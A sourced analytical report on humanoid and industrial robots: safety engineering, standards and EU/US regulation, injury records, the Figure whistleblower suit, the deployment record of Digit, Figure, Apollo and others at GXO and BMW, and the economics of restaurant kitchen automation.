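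A controller that measures distance and force works well for preventing collisions, but it won't prevent mistakes that involve no forbidden movement, such as slowly handing a resident a cup of scalding tea or putting a bottle of bleach on the drinks shelf. The practical remedy is to restrict what the robot may handle, so that an error in its control policy can't involve a dangerous object.

A humanoid has to keep its balance to stop safely, and in some humanoids, including Figure's, a learned model does the balancing. The maker must either show that this model can always bring the robot down safely or add a simple conventional controller that can do so without the model. A claim that a humanoid can work without a fence therefore deserves more scrutiny than the same claim about a small fixed cobot.

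Robot makers are trying to make their machines safer around people. Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst told investors that upcoming versions of Digit will be able to work alongside people (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*). Figure has covered its current model in soft materials and washable textiles, which reduce the force of a bump but not the weight of a falling robot. No customer has the next Digit yet, so buyers have no safety record against which to check Hurst's claim. Buyers should ask who certified each safety function, to what performance level, and what happens if the power fails while the robot is carrying its heaviest load.

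### The standards

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but insurers, inspectors and courts often use them to judge whether someone took reasonable care. As of December 2026, many of the rules that matter most for new kinds of robot are unfinished.

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Current edition from 2025 |
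| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots; the revision covers service robots generally | 2014 edition, with a final draft of its successor in June 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU requirements for high-risk AI in machines | AI that performs a safety function | Due to apply by 2 August 2028 |

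Part 1 of ISO 10218 is for robot makers and Part 2 is for the integrators who install the robots. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reports that the 2025 edition incorporated the specification on collaborative robots. It also reports that the United States adopts ISO 10218 as a national standard, R15.06, and expected a new version of R15.06 that year, so American buyers should check which edition a contract cites. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists other changes, including two robot classes, a test for the maximum force of a Class I robot, and cybersecurity requirements where security affects safety.

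Part 1 (ISO, 2025) does not cover hazards from uses with hygiene requirements, so a kitchen robot needs a separate assessment for food hygiene. It also excludes mobility hazards when a robot arm is mounted on a driverless truck.

Companies began using balancing robots before anyone had written a standard for them. BSI, the British standards body, found that the rules for driverless trucks exclude such machines, that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving about, and that ISO 13482 doesn't apply in industry. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the ISO working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the group began drafting in July 2025.

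The draft, ISO 25785-1, covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, such as a factory but not a care home corridor. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. ISO plans to cover integration separately in a Part 2, so the people who install humanoids may have to wait longer for guidance than the people who build them. In the meantime, a buyer's best protection is a written risk assessment for the site that explicitly covers falls.

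The relevant standard for care homes is ISO 13482. ISO describes the revised version as covering physical contact between people and service robots, and excluding industrial and medical applications. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook people with no training in using a robot. Care homes have many such people, because residents and visitors cannot take a safety course before they encounter a robot.

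### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. *The new European Machinery Regulation*, from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA), says there is no transitional period, so machines must meet the old rules through 19 January and the new ones from the next day.

The new regulation requires an outside assessment for a few kinds of high-risk machinery, including, according to the European Parliament's summary, safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A maker that relies on a neural network to detect people and stop the robot may therefore need an outside body to approve that function, while one that uses a conventional scanner and controller may not. The term "self-evolving" could be read to include or exclude a model that is trained once and then frozen, so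 makers should settle this with an assessment body before they finish the design.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would also have applied directly to such safety functions, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus changed that in July 2026. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should no longer need two separate assessments for one machine. The European Commission must instead write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires them to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP cautions that the level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

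The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. The law firm Cooley notes that AI that only assists users or improves performance doesn't automatically face the high-risk rules, provided its failure poses no risk to health or safety. This gives robot makers a legal reason, as well as an engineering one, to keep the learned policy separate from the system that protects people.

### American workplace rules and medical devices

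The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, has no standard specific to robots and applies general rules instead. Employers must guard dangerous machines, lock off the power before anyone services one, and keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. Inspectors can point to R15.06 as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard. Employers must report a death within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or an admission to hospital within 24 hours.

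A care robot comes under medical device law if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. In the United States, that means diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or affecting the structure or function of the body. The EU's definition also includes compensating for an injury or disability. A cart that carries linen is not a medical device under either definition. Powered patient lifts are medical devices in the United States, so a robot sold to lift patients would probably be one too. A robot arm sold to feed people who can't feed themselves is likely to be a medical device in the EU, but the same arm could be sold to serve food in a canteen without being one.

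The maker's stated purpose therefore matters more than the hardware. A home that uses a general-purpose robot for lifting against the maker's instructions takes on a risk that nobody has assessed. In the EU, AI in medical devices also stays directly under the AI Act. The law amending the Act classes such AI as high-risk if it is a safety component and the device needs an outside assessment. The duties for this high-risk AI start on 2 August 2028, according to Cooley.

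### Recorded injuries

In 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, became the first person known to have died in a robot accident. He had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand when the arm of a transfer vehicle struck him.

Later American deaths often followed a similar pattern. Researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a US federal agency, searched official death records and found 41 robot-related deaths at work between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots that struck someone while running under their own power, and many of the victims were doing maintenance. The total averages fewer than two deaths a year, out of about 5,000 deaths from workplace injuries in the US each year.

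Non-fatal injuries are more common than deaths. An academic analysis of the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 that caused 93 injuries. Stationary robots mostly severed fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. The true totals are higher, because the reports leave out less serious injuries and many workplaces that state agencies inspect.

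The figures indicate that conventional robots kill few people and that the most dangerous moment is when someone goes in to fix one. They can't show how safe a humanoid would be among untrained people, because nearly all the robots they cover worked in fenced cells or moved along factory and warehouse floors. Robots can also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous work. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, describes Digit's tasks as repetitive, dirty and likely to injure the people who do them. A fair comparison would count the injuries a robot prevents, such as strained backs, as well as the harm it causes.

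### The lawsuit against Figure

Humanoid makers publish little about their own safety testing, so a lawsuit is one of the main public sources on it. Robert Gruendel, formerly Figure's head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. His central claim is that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025).

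The blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* details Gruendel's allegations against Figure. He says that in impact tests the Figure 02 robot produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain, enough to fracture an adult's skull. He says that a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator, left a gash about six millimetres deep and narrowly missed an employee. He also accuses the company of dropping certification of the emergency stop, and of removing a safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), by the French law firm DDG, adds that Figure allegedly had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses.

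Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called his allegations "falsehoods". Gruendel says he received a raise and a good review weeks before his dismissal on 2 September 2025. The timing helps him because one of the California laws he relies on presumes retaliation when a dismissal comes within 90 days of a safety complaint, though the employer can rebut this. In a LinkedIn post that June, he praised the company's "safety-forward approach", which helps Figure a little, but the post was mainly about the battery.

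No court appears to have ruled on the claims in the year since, so they remain one side's account. The impact figure is the least surprising claim, because any strong, fast arm can break bones, which is why factories fence such arms off. The allegations about the emergency stop and the missing incident records would be more serious if true, since they concern the system that is supposed to protect people when the learned policy fails. Buyers can ask any maker for its emergency-stop certificate and its log of near misses.

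### Security

Most new robots connect to a network for updates, monitoring and remote help when they get stuck, and an attacker could get in through any of these connections. The weaknesses are usually the same as in other connected devices: passwords or keys shared by every unit of a model, wireless set-up that accepts commands from strangers, and updates installed without checking where they came from. In 2025 security researchers showed that several walking robots already on sale had such flaws. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take over one robot, which could then attack others nearby.

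An intruder who controls a robot can move it and watch through its cameras, which in a care home may show a resident's bedroom. The separate safety controller limits the physical danger, provided nobody can change its settings over the network. If the app that starts the robot also sets its speed limit and stopping distance, an attacker can change those too. A site should keep robots on their own network, allow changes to safety settings only at the machine, and get a written commitment from the maker on how many years it will supply security updates. It should also know who can steer the robot remotely and keep a record of every remote session.

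## What robots do today in factories and warehouses

Conventional robots already do much of the factory work that suits them. In car plants, robot arms do nearly all the body-shop welding. They also do most of the painting, which follows the same path for every body of a given model and exposes people to harmful fumes. The largest use of conventional robots overall is handling, such as loading presses, emptying moulds and stacking boxes on pallets. According to the International Federation of Robotics, almost half of new industrial robots in 2022 were for handling, about a sixth for welding and about a ninth for assembly.

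In the final assembly hall of the same plant, people still do most of the work. They fit seats, trim, hoses and wiring harnesses (the bundles of cable that run through a car). A harness changes shape whenever someone picks it up, and the worker threads it through the body and pushes in the connectors largely by feel. Consecutive cars may also need different harnesses.

Other jobs stay manual mainly because automating them costs too much. Kitting, for example, means collecting the parts for one product into a tray, and a plant may stock thousands of parts in dozens of kinds of packaging. An arm can feed a lathe that makes the same part for months, but each new part may need a new gripper and program. If the changeover takes two hours and the batch runs for four, the arm is idle a third of the time. A learned policy that can handle a new part after little preparation would save most of those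 two hours, so it could pay off even if it worked no faster than today's arms.

### Wages and vacancies

Employers usually say they are interested in robots because workers are in short supply. Factory labor costs are also high enough to make robots attractive, at about $30 an hour before benefits in the United States and €49.50 an hour including benefits in Germany.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted a little over 400,000 manufacturing vacancies in mid-2025, down from nearly a million in 2022. That was roughly 3% of manufacturing jobs. Britain's Office for National Statistics counted about 50,000, which was roughly 2% of manufacturing jobs and about half the 2022 peak. Both totals include vacancies for engineers and electricians, whom no robot on sale could replace.

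Turnover may matter more to an employer than the number of vacancies. In *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need* (Brady, 2026), Patrick Kelleher, chief executive of the logistics company GXO, said that a quarter of warehouse staff leave each year and that the industry can't find enough people. If that rate held for all 150,000 of GXO's employees, the company would have to replace 37,500 people a year. GXO wants to present its robots as helpers for its staff, which may have led Kelleher to stress the shortage, but recruiting on that scale is expensive in any case.

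### How many humanoids have a job

Most humanoid robots shipped today do not go to work in factories or warehouses. The market research firm IDC, whose figures appear in Sellers (2026), *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, counted almost 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, against about 18,500 in all of 2025. It estimates that about 70% of the 2026 robots went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres. The share put to real work rose from about 16% in 2025 (roughly 3,000 robots) to about 30% in the first half of 2026 (roughly 7,500).

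HSBC gives a higher share for China, with about half of demand coming from factories, 30% from government and private programmes and 20% from exhibitions. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investor's reading of the public record, compares that estimate with a much lower one from the founder of LinkerBot, who thinks only a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids installed last year are working. Both estimates can be right, because a factory may buy a robot to collect training data or run a pilot.

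Robots also work outside factories. According to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter of 2026 and attributed most of the growth to theme parks, shops and public venues.

The table sorts the best-documented cases in industry by what the customer has committed to.

| Robot and site | Task | Robots | Published output | Status |
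|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, GXO, Georgia | Totes from mobile robots to a conveyor | 3 | Over 100,000 totes | Paid work |
| Digit, Schaeffler, United States | Moving totes | 3 or 8 | About 25,000 totes | Paid work; the customer is also an investor |
| Digit, Toyota, Canada | Repetitive handling | 7 contracted | None | Paid work, starting in 2026 |
| Figure 02, BMW, South Carolina | Loading sheet metal | 2 | Over 90,000 parts | Pilot, finished in 2025 |
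| Figure 03, BMW, South Carolina | Putting parts in order | Not published | None | Demonstration |
| Apollo, GXO | Picking, packing, moving totes | Up to 1,000 planned | 96% of a person's pace, in tests | Letter of intent |
| Cruzr, UBTECH's own plant, China | Unloading pallets, restocking bins | Not published | None | The maker's own use |
| Optimus, Tesla | Industrial work, planned | None sold | None | Early production |

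### Agility's Digit

Agility's Digit has the longest commercial record of any humanoid robot. At GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, mobile robots bring plastic totes, Digit lifts them onto a conveyor, and Agility's Arc software coordinates the handover. GXO has rented the robots since June 2024. *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses* (Peachey, 2026) reports that the company will add two more American sites. Work there should start in early 2027.

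GXO's repeat order for Digit, after watching the robot for more than two years, is better evidence than a video. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility’s First Humanoid Robot Customer Just Came Back For More*, cites the order as proof that Digit is doing "a fantastic job", and quotes Kelleher saying that the robots create "measurable value". But Kelleher has also said that GXO's humanoids have not yet earned a return, and he expects one in a couple of years. GXO is probably paying in part to learn where humanoids are useful.

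The other customers are at earlier stages. Schaeffler, a German maker of industrial parts, says that three Digits work in its American plants, while Agility's slides list eight. Toyota's Canadian subsidiary has contracted for seven after a pilot, and three were arriving in April. The farm-equipment maker AGCO will start a pilot in 2027. Mercado Libre has signed an agreement for a site in Texas, and Amazon announced tests in 2023.

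In December 2026 the US Air Force joined this list, although its contract pays for research. Nexithon Technologies' *The Air Force Bought a Dispatcher, Not a Humanoid* (2026) describes an award of just under $2 million to Asylon, which already inspects aircraft at a Georgia depot with drones and four-legged robots. Over 18 months Asylon will connect Digit to the same control software, aiming to let one person supervise five or more robots. That ratio is still a research goal, so buyers shouldn't assume it in their own cost estimates.

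### Figure's robots at BMW

BMW's first test of a Figure humanoid robot lasted several weeks, according to BMW Group. Figure and BMW later gave different accounts of the robots' work. In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, described a "fleet" of robots performing "end-to-end operations" for the carmaker. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until March a single robot had practised outside production hours, and that one robot was now doing the same limited task during production.

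The project later grew to two robots and lasted 11 months. Together the robots ran for 1,250 hours, about as long as one robot would run in six months of ten-hour weekday shifts.

Pace was also a weakness. Holm (2026), writing for the site Live in the Future, says the robots met their target of one cycle every 84 seconds. At three parts a cycle, that would be 129 parts an hour, but the robots averaged 72. They may have met the target while moving but spent almost half their running time waiting for racks, the welder or a person. Holm estimates the cost at $104 an hour, while the same site later reported a BMW contract at $25 an hour, which shows how little outsiders know about what BMW pays.

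In 2026 Figure's next model moved to a harder task at the same plant. *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* (Boeriu, 2026) describes the task as sequencing, or putting parts in the order the assembly line will need them. The robot has to step and turn as it works instead of standing at one fixture. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls this a "first demonstration" and does not claim regular production. BMW is also testing a humanoid from Hexagon Robotics in Leipzig, and describes all these machines as a supplement to its existing automation.

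### Apptronik, Tesla and the Chinese makers

GXO's largest plan involves Apollo, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik. The two companies have tried it on more than 50 logistics tasks at Apptronik's test site. Trials in working warehouses will follow in 2027, each with agreed targets for productivity and safety. If the trials succeed, GXO will rent up to 1,000 of the robots over four years.

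In tests such as kitting, Apollo reached 96% of the human benchmark, according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). That is almost twice the ratio JPMorgan assumes for humanoids. If Apollo sustained it through whole shifts and ran two shifts, its work would cost close to a warehouse wage. But the test score doesn't include stoppages at a live site, which the 2027 trials should measure. GXO has less reason than most companies to exaggerate Apollo's prospects because it also works with rival makers. It has had more than 45 humanoid pilots so far, according to Koetsier's *GXO Doubles Down On Humanoids With Plan For Up To 1,000* (2026).

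News about Tesla's humanoid robots is mostly about making them, with little on the work they do. Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that most of the Fremont line is in place and that Musk expects it to take a year or more to reach its full rate. Sales to other companies should begin around the end of 2027, starting with robots for industrial, dangerous or round-the-clock work.

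UBTECH, a Chinese maker listed in Hong Kong, opened a plant in Liuzhou in September that can build more than 10,000 humanoids a year, or one every ten minutes. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) cautions that the only evidence for that pace is a simulation and a very recent start-up. UBTECH's own wheeled humanoids do real work in the plant, where they unload pallets, restock bins and carry parts between stations alongside driverless carts and forklifts, but UBTECH also sells these robots.

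Other Chinese results are more specific. PIABOT's G2 completed 2,283 tasks in an eight-hour trial without an error, and cut the cycle time for a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. At that speed, the robot must have worked almost without a pause. An error-free run that long supports a success rate of about 99.87% or better, if the trials were independent. This is among the strongest public results for factory work, though it covers only one shift on one part. Aitu's sewing robots separate pieces of fabric correctly 97% of the time, with an estimated payback of 18 months. That is about one failure in 33 pieces, which is tolerable only if the machine can try again or someone is close enough to step in.

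### Amazon

Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in 2025. Most are low machines that carry shelves across a fenced floor. Others include Proteus, which moves carts among people, and two arms, Sparrow, which picks individual items, and Cardinal, which stacks packages. The company now runs a model with 62 billion parameters on 500 robots, or one in 2,000, according to HumanoidMegaHub. So even the company with perhaps the most data and money in the field is at an early stage with its largest models.

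Amazon's interest in Digit is harder to interpret because it is both testing the robot and investing in its maker, Agility. Sacra's *Revenue Concentration Risk with Anchor Customers* argues that early deals with Amazon and GXO may only help both companies learn where humanoids fit, while they keep other machines available.

### Reading a deployment claim

People typically summarize Agility's progress by saying that Digit has worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites and moved more than 100,000 totes for GXO. These figures are probably accurate, but a buyer needs to know what each one includes.

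Agility's filing describes its nine sites as places where its Digit robot is in use or soon will be, according to 智东西's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026). Nexithon Technologies finds only one deployment, at the warehouse in Flowery Branch, that a customer has confirmed with an output figure.

MoveTheNeedle.news describes the 65,000 hours as coming from customer programmes as well as regular operations, so they include pilots. Three robots working one shift every weekday from June 2024 to the end of 2025 would log about 9,500 hours. Even if GXO ran them for two shifts, most of the hours must have come from elsewhere, and Agility hasn't published what the robots produced in them.

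The reported total works out to between 250 and 400 totes per working day for the whole site, depending on the period counted. Demaitre (2026), in *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger*, places all the totes in 2025, while Nexithon Technologies counts from 2024. A person moving one tote every ten seconds would finish a day's worth in between 40 minutes and a little over an hour. The real total may be higher, because GXO was still using the same round number in October 2026. The station may also receive few totes, in which case GXO paid for robot capacity it didn't use.

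Revenue is the hardest number to inflate, because auditors check it. Agility took in $1.8 million in 2025, up from $310,000 the year before, but 64% came from companies with close ties to it, such as shareholders. Its cost of sales was two and a half times its revenue. In the first half of 2026 it took in $174,362 and sold no robots. At the list rent of $8,500 a month, that equals the rent on about three and a half robots. More were probably working, because older contracts may be cheaper and purchased robots bring in only service fees, but hardly hundreds. Agility's paid trial programme costs a customer about $500,000, so one completed trial would have brought in nearly three times that half-year's revenue.

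Agility also advertises more than $300 million of committed orders for the next Digit. All of that is the 1,000-robot order with the warrants. The buyer is a related party, and the order depends on Agility meeting agreed milestones and specifications. Agility has built about ten robots of that model. The order could become the largest humanoid deployment outside China, but for now the deployment is only planned.

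The same checks apply to any maker's figures: who confirmed them, how many robots and hours they cover, whether the customer pays and has no stake in the supplier, and how often people help. Agility has published accuracy of about 98% "while on-task", which excludes time when the robot was off task, but not how many tasks needed a person. At 250 totes a day, a 2% error rate would be five mishandled totes.

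### Where pilots stall

A robot that sequences parts needs data from the plant's software on which car comes next, and the line needs a signal when the robot stops. According to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026), BMW's project depends on data, interfaces, governance and IT architecture. Much of this integration work is specific to the site, so a second plant has to do it again.

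On an assembly line, one slow station delays everything after it. BMW's robots took about 150 seconds per cycle on average, against a target of 84. Delays matter less in a warehouse because totes can wait in a queue, which may be one reason Digit's paid work began there.

Deployed Digit robots work in safeguarded cells that keep people away from them. When a tote tips over inside the cell, someone has to stop the robot, go in, set the tote upright and restart the robot. This takes longer than reaching across an open workbench to fix it. Agility's Jonathan Hurst calls safety "the biggest blocker to adoption". Kelleher is more concerned about the robots' hands. GXO wants one machine that can both unload a truck and sort lipstick, and some of its humanoids can now do one or the other.

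**Upkeep.** The specification that Agility published in September for the next Digit gives 90 minutes of running and nine minutes of charging, or almost 22 hours of running a day. Demaitre reported in June that the robot would run for about 22 hours on a charge, but that figure was probably hours per day. On this schedule, Digit would charge about 14 times a day, or more than 5,000 times a year, and no customer has yet seen how this affects the battery. Buyers also depend on the maker to stay in business. In 2026, Agility's auditor doubted that the company could last another year without new money. Its stock market listing has since raised about $465 million. Enchanted Tools, a French robot maker, has gone into liquidation.

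Sellers points out that each of these deployments covers one task in one controlled area. A humanoid needs about two shifts of work to compete on cost, and a single task rarely provides that much. Giving the robot several tasks could fill the time, but Le Fil Robotique notes that no humanoid yet moves on its own among dozens of stations, and that Mercedes-Benz limits its trial of Apollo to moving components and simple quality checks.

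### How many firms have gone beyond trials

Only 3% of companies have broadly integrated physical AI into their operations, and 5% report that it has already transformed them, according to Deloitte Taiwan figures in Chuang (2026), *Physical AI targets factory assembly pain points*. At least 2% of companies claim a transformation without broad integration, which suggests that the 5% figure reflects enthusiasm as much as change. Deloitte sells advice on adopting physical AI, so it has an interest in showing that companies lag behind and that they could catch up. It attributes the slow pace to compliance and safety, which matches Hurst's experience.

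In January 2026 the research and advisory firm Gartner predicted that fewer than 100 companies would take humanoid robots past the experimental stage by 2028, and that fewer than 20 would put them into production in factories or supply chains. The number of paying customers so far fits that forecast, at least outside China. China's government wants the capacity to deploy humanoids by the ten thousand by the end of 2026, and its state-backed programmes could create demand that an ordinary business case would not.

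### Arms with AI, or humanoids

Learned policies also run on ordinary arms, so better software doesn't by itself favour humanoids. The best argument for arms is the work humanoids do today. A humanoid that moves totes between two fixed points in a safeguarded cell gets no advantage from its legs, and an arm bolted to the floor could do the same job. At BMW, a conventional arm next to the humanoids did the welding.

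Buyers' spending also favors purpose-built robots over humanoids. GXO will start installing robotic arms, pallet-moving robots, sorting machines and AI cameras across its American sites in early 2027, months before the first large group of Apollo humanoids could arrive. Those purchases don't depend on trials. The Japanese retailer Aeon opened a logistics hub in October with more than 90 robots that reportedly work at three to four times a person's pace. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots, which are arms on wheeled bases, unload about as many boxes in a day as the published total of totes that the humanoid Digit has moved at GXO. Gartner also expects wheeled, purpose-built robots to do better than humanoids in busy warehouses for now.

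There are two serious replies. First, arms with learned policies also have a thin record. The bag-packing arms at Siemens, for example, were far from reliable enough for production, and AI-controlled arms remain unproven at the jobs that conventional programming can't do. Second, an arm needs its own installation at every station, which is hard to justify for a task that takes 20 minutes a day. A humanoid that could do ten such tasks would have no real competitor except a person. The number of humanoids in real work is also growing several times faster than sales of industrial robots, although from a tiny base.

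For the next few years, robot arms look like a better choice than humanoids in most factories, because they already have a market of more than 600,000 units a year, trained installers and fixed programs to fall back on when a learned policy fails. Humanoids have a better chance in warehouses and older plants, where the work is spread out and the layout can't change. GXO's trials in 2027 will be the first real test of this, provided the company publishes the robots' hours, their pace and how often people had to step in.

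## Why restaurant kitchens are hard to automate

Warehouses can queue totes until a robot is free, but restaurants can't spread out their cooking as easily because hot food doesn't keep long. They make most food after someone orders it, and most people order within the same few hours. A machine big enough for the lunch rush is therefore nearly idle by mid-afternoon.

Restaurants have strong reasons to automate anyway. PYMNTS's *Wonder's Robot Cooks Circles Around Every Human on the Line* (2026) puts labour at a median of 36.5% of sales in American full-service restaurants, and only 42% of the country's restaurants made a profit in 2024. American hotels and restaurants also lose the equivalent of roughly 70% of their staff in a typical year, while GXO's chief executive puts turnover in warehouses at a quarter.

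### The work, task by task

| Task | What machines do today | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Wash, cut and precook in bulk, mostly in food plants | Chop fresh produce, boil rice, refill containers |
| Portioning | Weigh and drop dozens of ingredients | Add delicate items such as herbs and avocado |
| Frying | Lower, time, shake and drain the baskets | Season, bag, change the oil |
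| Stir-frying | Heat and turn the pot, add ingredients on schedule | Write the recipes, deal with mistakes |
| Assembly | Fill bowls | Stack burgers, roll wraps, arrange plates |
| Cleaning | Wash dishes | Take machines apart, scrub surfaces |
| Serving | Carry trays to the table | Load the trays, take orders, handle complaints |

Bowls are the easiest meal for a robot to assemble because it can drop the ingredients in. A burger has to be stacked neatly, and a wrap has to be folded, which robots using learned policies are only beginning to manage.

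Most kitchen robots are built for specific tasks and use little of the learning that defines physical AI. One exception is R-noid, a wheeled humanoid that runs on Physical Intelligence's models. *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (Popa, 2026) describes it packing orders and loading boxes, which are peripheral kitchen tasks.

Frying suits a robot arm because the baskets, the oil and the cooking times hardly change. The best-known frying robot, Flippy, is made by the American company Miso Robotics and hangs from a rail above the fryers. Miso reportedly charged about $3,000 a month to rent one in 2022. To cover that rent, Flippy has to replace a worker who costs $21 an hour for about 1,700 hours a year, or almost five hours every day. Few restaurants have someone who does nothing but fry for that long. The burger chain White Castle announced plans in 2022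 to put Flippy in 100 restaurants, but the rollout fell well short of that in the following years.

Serving robots have spread further than kitchen robots. The Japanese restaurant group Skylark had about 3,000 by the end of 2022. These wheeled shelves save staff the walk between kitchen and table, so they pay best in large dining rooms with wide aisles. The American chain Chili's paused its trial in 2022 because the robots were slow and got in the way of staff.

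### Food plants are a different business

A factory that makes ready meals may fill thousands of identical trays before it changes recipe. Workers along a conveyor each scoop the same ingredient for hours. Chef Robotics, a San Francisco company, rents out AI-guided robot arms that do this work instead. The AI matters because food such as curry or chopped vegetables changes shape in the tub with every scoop.

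The company says its arms have handled more than 120 million servings. PYMNTS's *Robot Arms Finally Crack the Meal Assembly Line* (2026) reports that one customer, Café Spice, doubled or tripled the output of each line and cut excess food in the trays by 67%. Another, Amy's Kitchen, raised labour productivity by 17%, or the same output from about 15% fewer hours. These results come from the supplier's side, and the gap between the two customers suggests that the gain depends heavily on how the line ran before the robots arrived.

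Restaurant kitchens are hard to automate partly because each customer picks a different handful of ingredients from fifty or more, so a robot arm would have to change tubs and tools every few seconds. Restaurants can buy more of their food already cut or cooked from a plant, as burger chains do with frozen fries. That moves the work to where machines are cheapest, but it doesn't suit a chain that markets its food as freshly prepared.

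### The main systems in restaurants

The most widely used bowl machine is the Infinite Kitchen, which the salad chain Sweetgreen developed. Sweetgreen sold it in December 2025 to Wonder, an American company that runs many restaurant brands from shared kitchens. A turntable spins each bowl while dispensers drop in the ordered ingredients. At the end of 2025, 30 of Sweetgreen's 281 restaurants had the machine.

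Wonder's version, the Infinite Makeline, opened in Manhattan this autumn. It makes up to 500 bowls an hour from 68 ingredients and serves six of the company's brands, according to Fast Casual's *Wonder debuts automated bowl-assembly system, plans Northeast and Texas expansion* (2026). Wonder's chief executive, Marc Lore, says a worker makes "probably 30 an hour, maybe 45", but that he doesn't know the exact number (Gerut, 2026, *Marc Lore’s robots make 500 burrito bowls an hour*). Lore wants to take Wonder public early next year, so he has a reason to favour a flattering comparison.

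Germany's first robot restaurant, Robyn's, opened in Leipzig's main station in September with a kitchen from the Hamburg company goodBytz. *Erstes Roboter-Restaurant in Deutschland* (Jendrischik, 2026) describes a kitchen with three robot arms. Two cook on eight induction hobs with rotating pots, and the third carries used pots to the dishwasher. The kitchen makes 80 to 120 bowls an hour and takes up about 15 square metres. One employee cooks the rice, pasta and potatoes in advance, chops fresh peppers, refills the ingredient stores and looks after the guests.

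In Beijing, a canteen whose robots wash, cut and stir-fry can feed 500 people in little more than an hour with three staff, according to People's Daily Online's *ロボットシェフが続々 AIやロボットの活用進む飲食業界* (2026). A canteen is easier to automate than a restaurant because it can cook a short menu in large batches, as a food plant does. The outlet belongs to the Chinese state, which promotes robotics, and the article doesn't report how many people the canteen employed before it used robots.

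### Why demand matters more than capacity

At 40 bowls an hour per person, a machine that makes 500 does the work of about 12 people, but only while customers order 500 bowls an hour. Nation's Restaurant News' *Sweetgreen’s bet on technology pays off with 10% higher checks* put average sales at $2.9 million a year for each Sweetgreen restaurant. At about $16 a bowl, that is roughly 500 bowls a day, which the machine could make in an hour.

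Suppose those 500 bowls arrive as follows.

| Part of the day | Hours | Bowls an hour | Assembly work, in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch | 2 | 150 | 3.75 |
| Dinner | 2 | 40 | 1 |
| Quiet hours | 6 | 20 | 0.5 |

The machine does the work of about four people at lunch but only half a person in a quiet hour. Saving half a worker's time doesn't let the restaurant cut a position, and one worker has to stay on the line all day to refill the dispensers, add the avocado and hand over the bowls. By hand, the line needs 16 hours of staff time a day (four people for two hours, then one for eight). With the machine it needs ten, and the six hours saved all fall at lunch.

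The Leipzig restaurant has the same mismatch on a smaller scale. The owner's target is 150 meals a day, which the kitchen could cook in under two hours at full speed. But a single employee runs the restaurant from opening to closing. If an ordinary kitchen of that size needs at least two people for 12 hours, the robots save 12 hours of labor a day, twice as much as the much faster bowl machine in the example. Reducing the minimum crew in a small kitchen therefore saves more labor than reducing the lunchtime crew.

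Wonder is pursuing both kinds of saving. Lore says three people can run all 26 of its brands late at night, with one at the hot line, one finishing dishes and one handing orders to drivers. Pooling brands also sends more orders through each machine. It does less to spread orders across the day, because people still want lunch at about the same time whichever brand they choose.

### How long a machine takes to pay for itself

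Restaurant Dive reported in 2024 that an Infinite Kitchen added $450,000 to $500,000 to the cost of a new restaurant. That is about a year's starting pay for 14 full-time kitchen workers in Washington at $16.63 an hour. The table uses the demand example, with a quarter added to the wage for taxes and benefits, and assumes the restaurant opens 365 days a year. A sales pitch could instead count a full-time wage for each of the 12 people the machine replaces and promise payback in little more than a year.

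| What the machine brings in | Worth a year | Years to recover $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three fewer people for the two lunch hours | $46,000 | 11 |
| Three fewer four-hour lunch shifts | $91,000 | 5.5 |
| The same shifts at a $30 wage | $164,000 | 3 |
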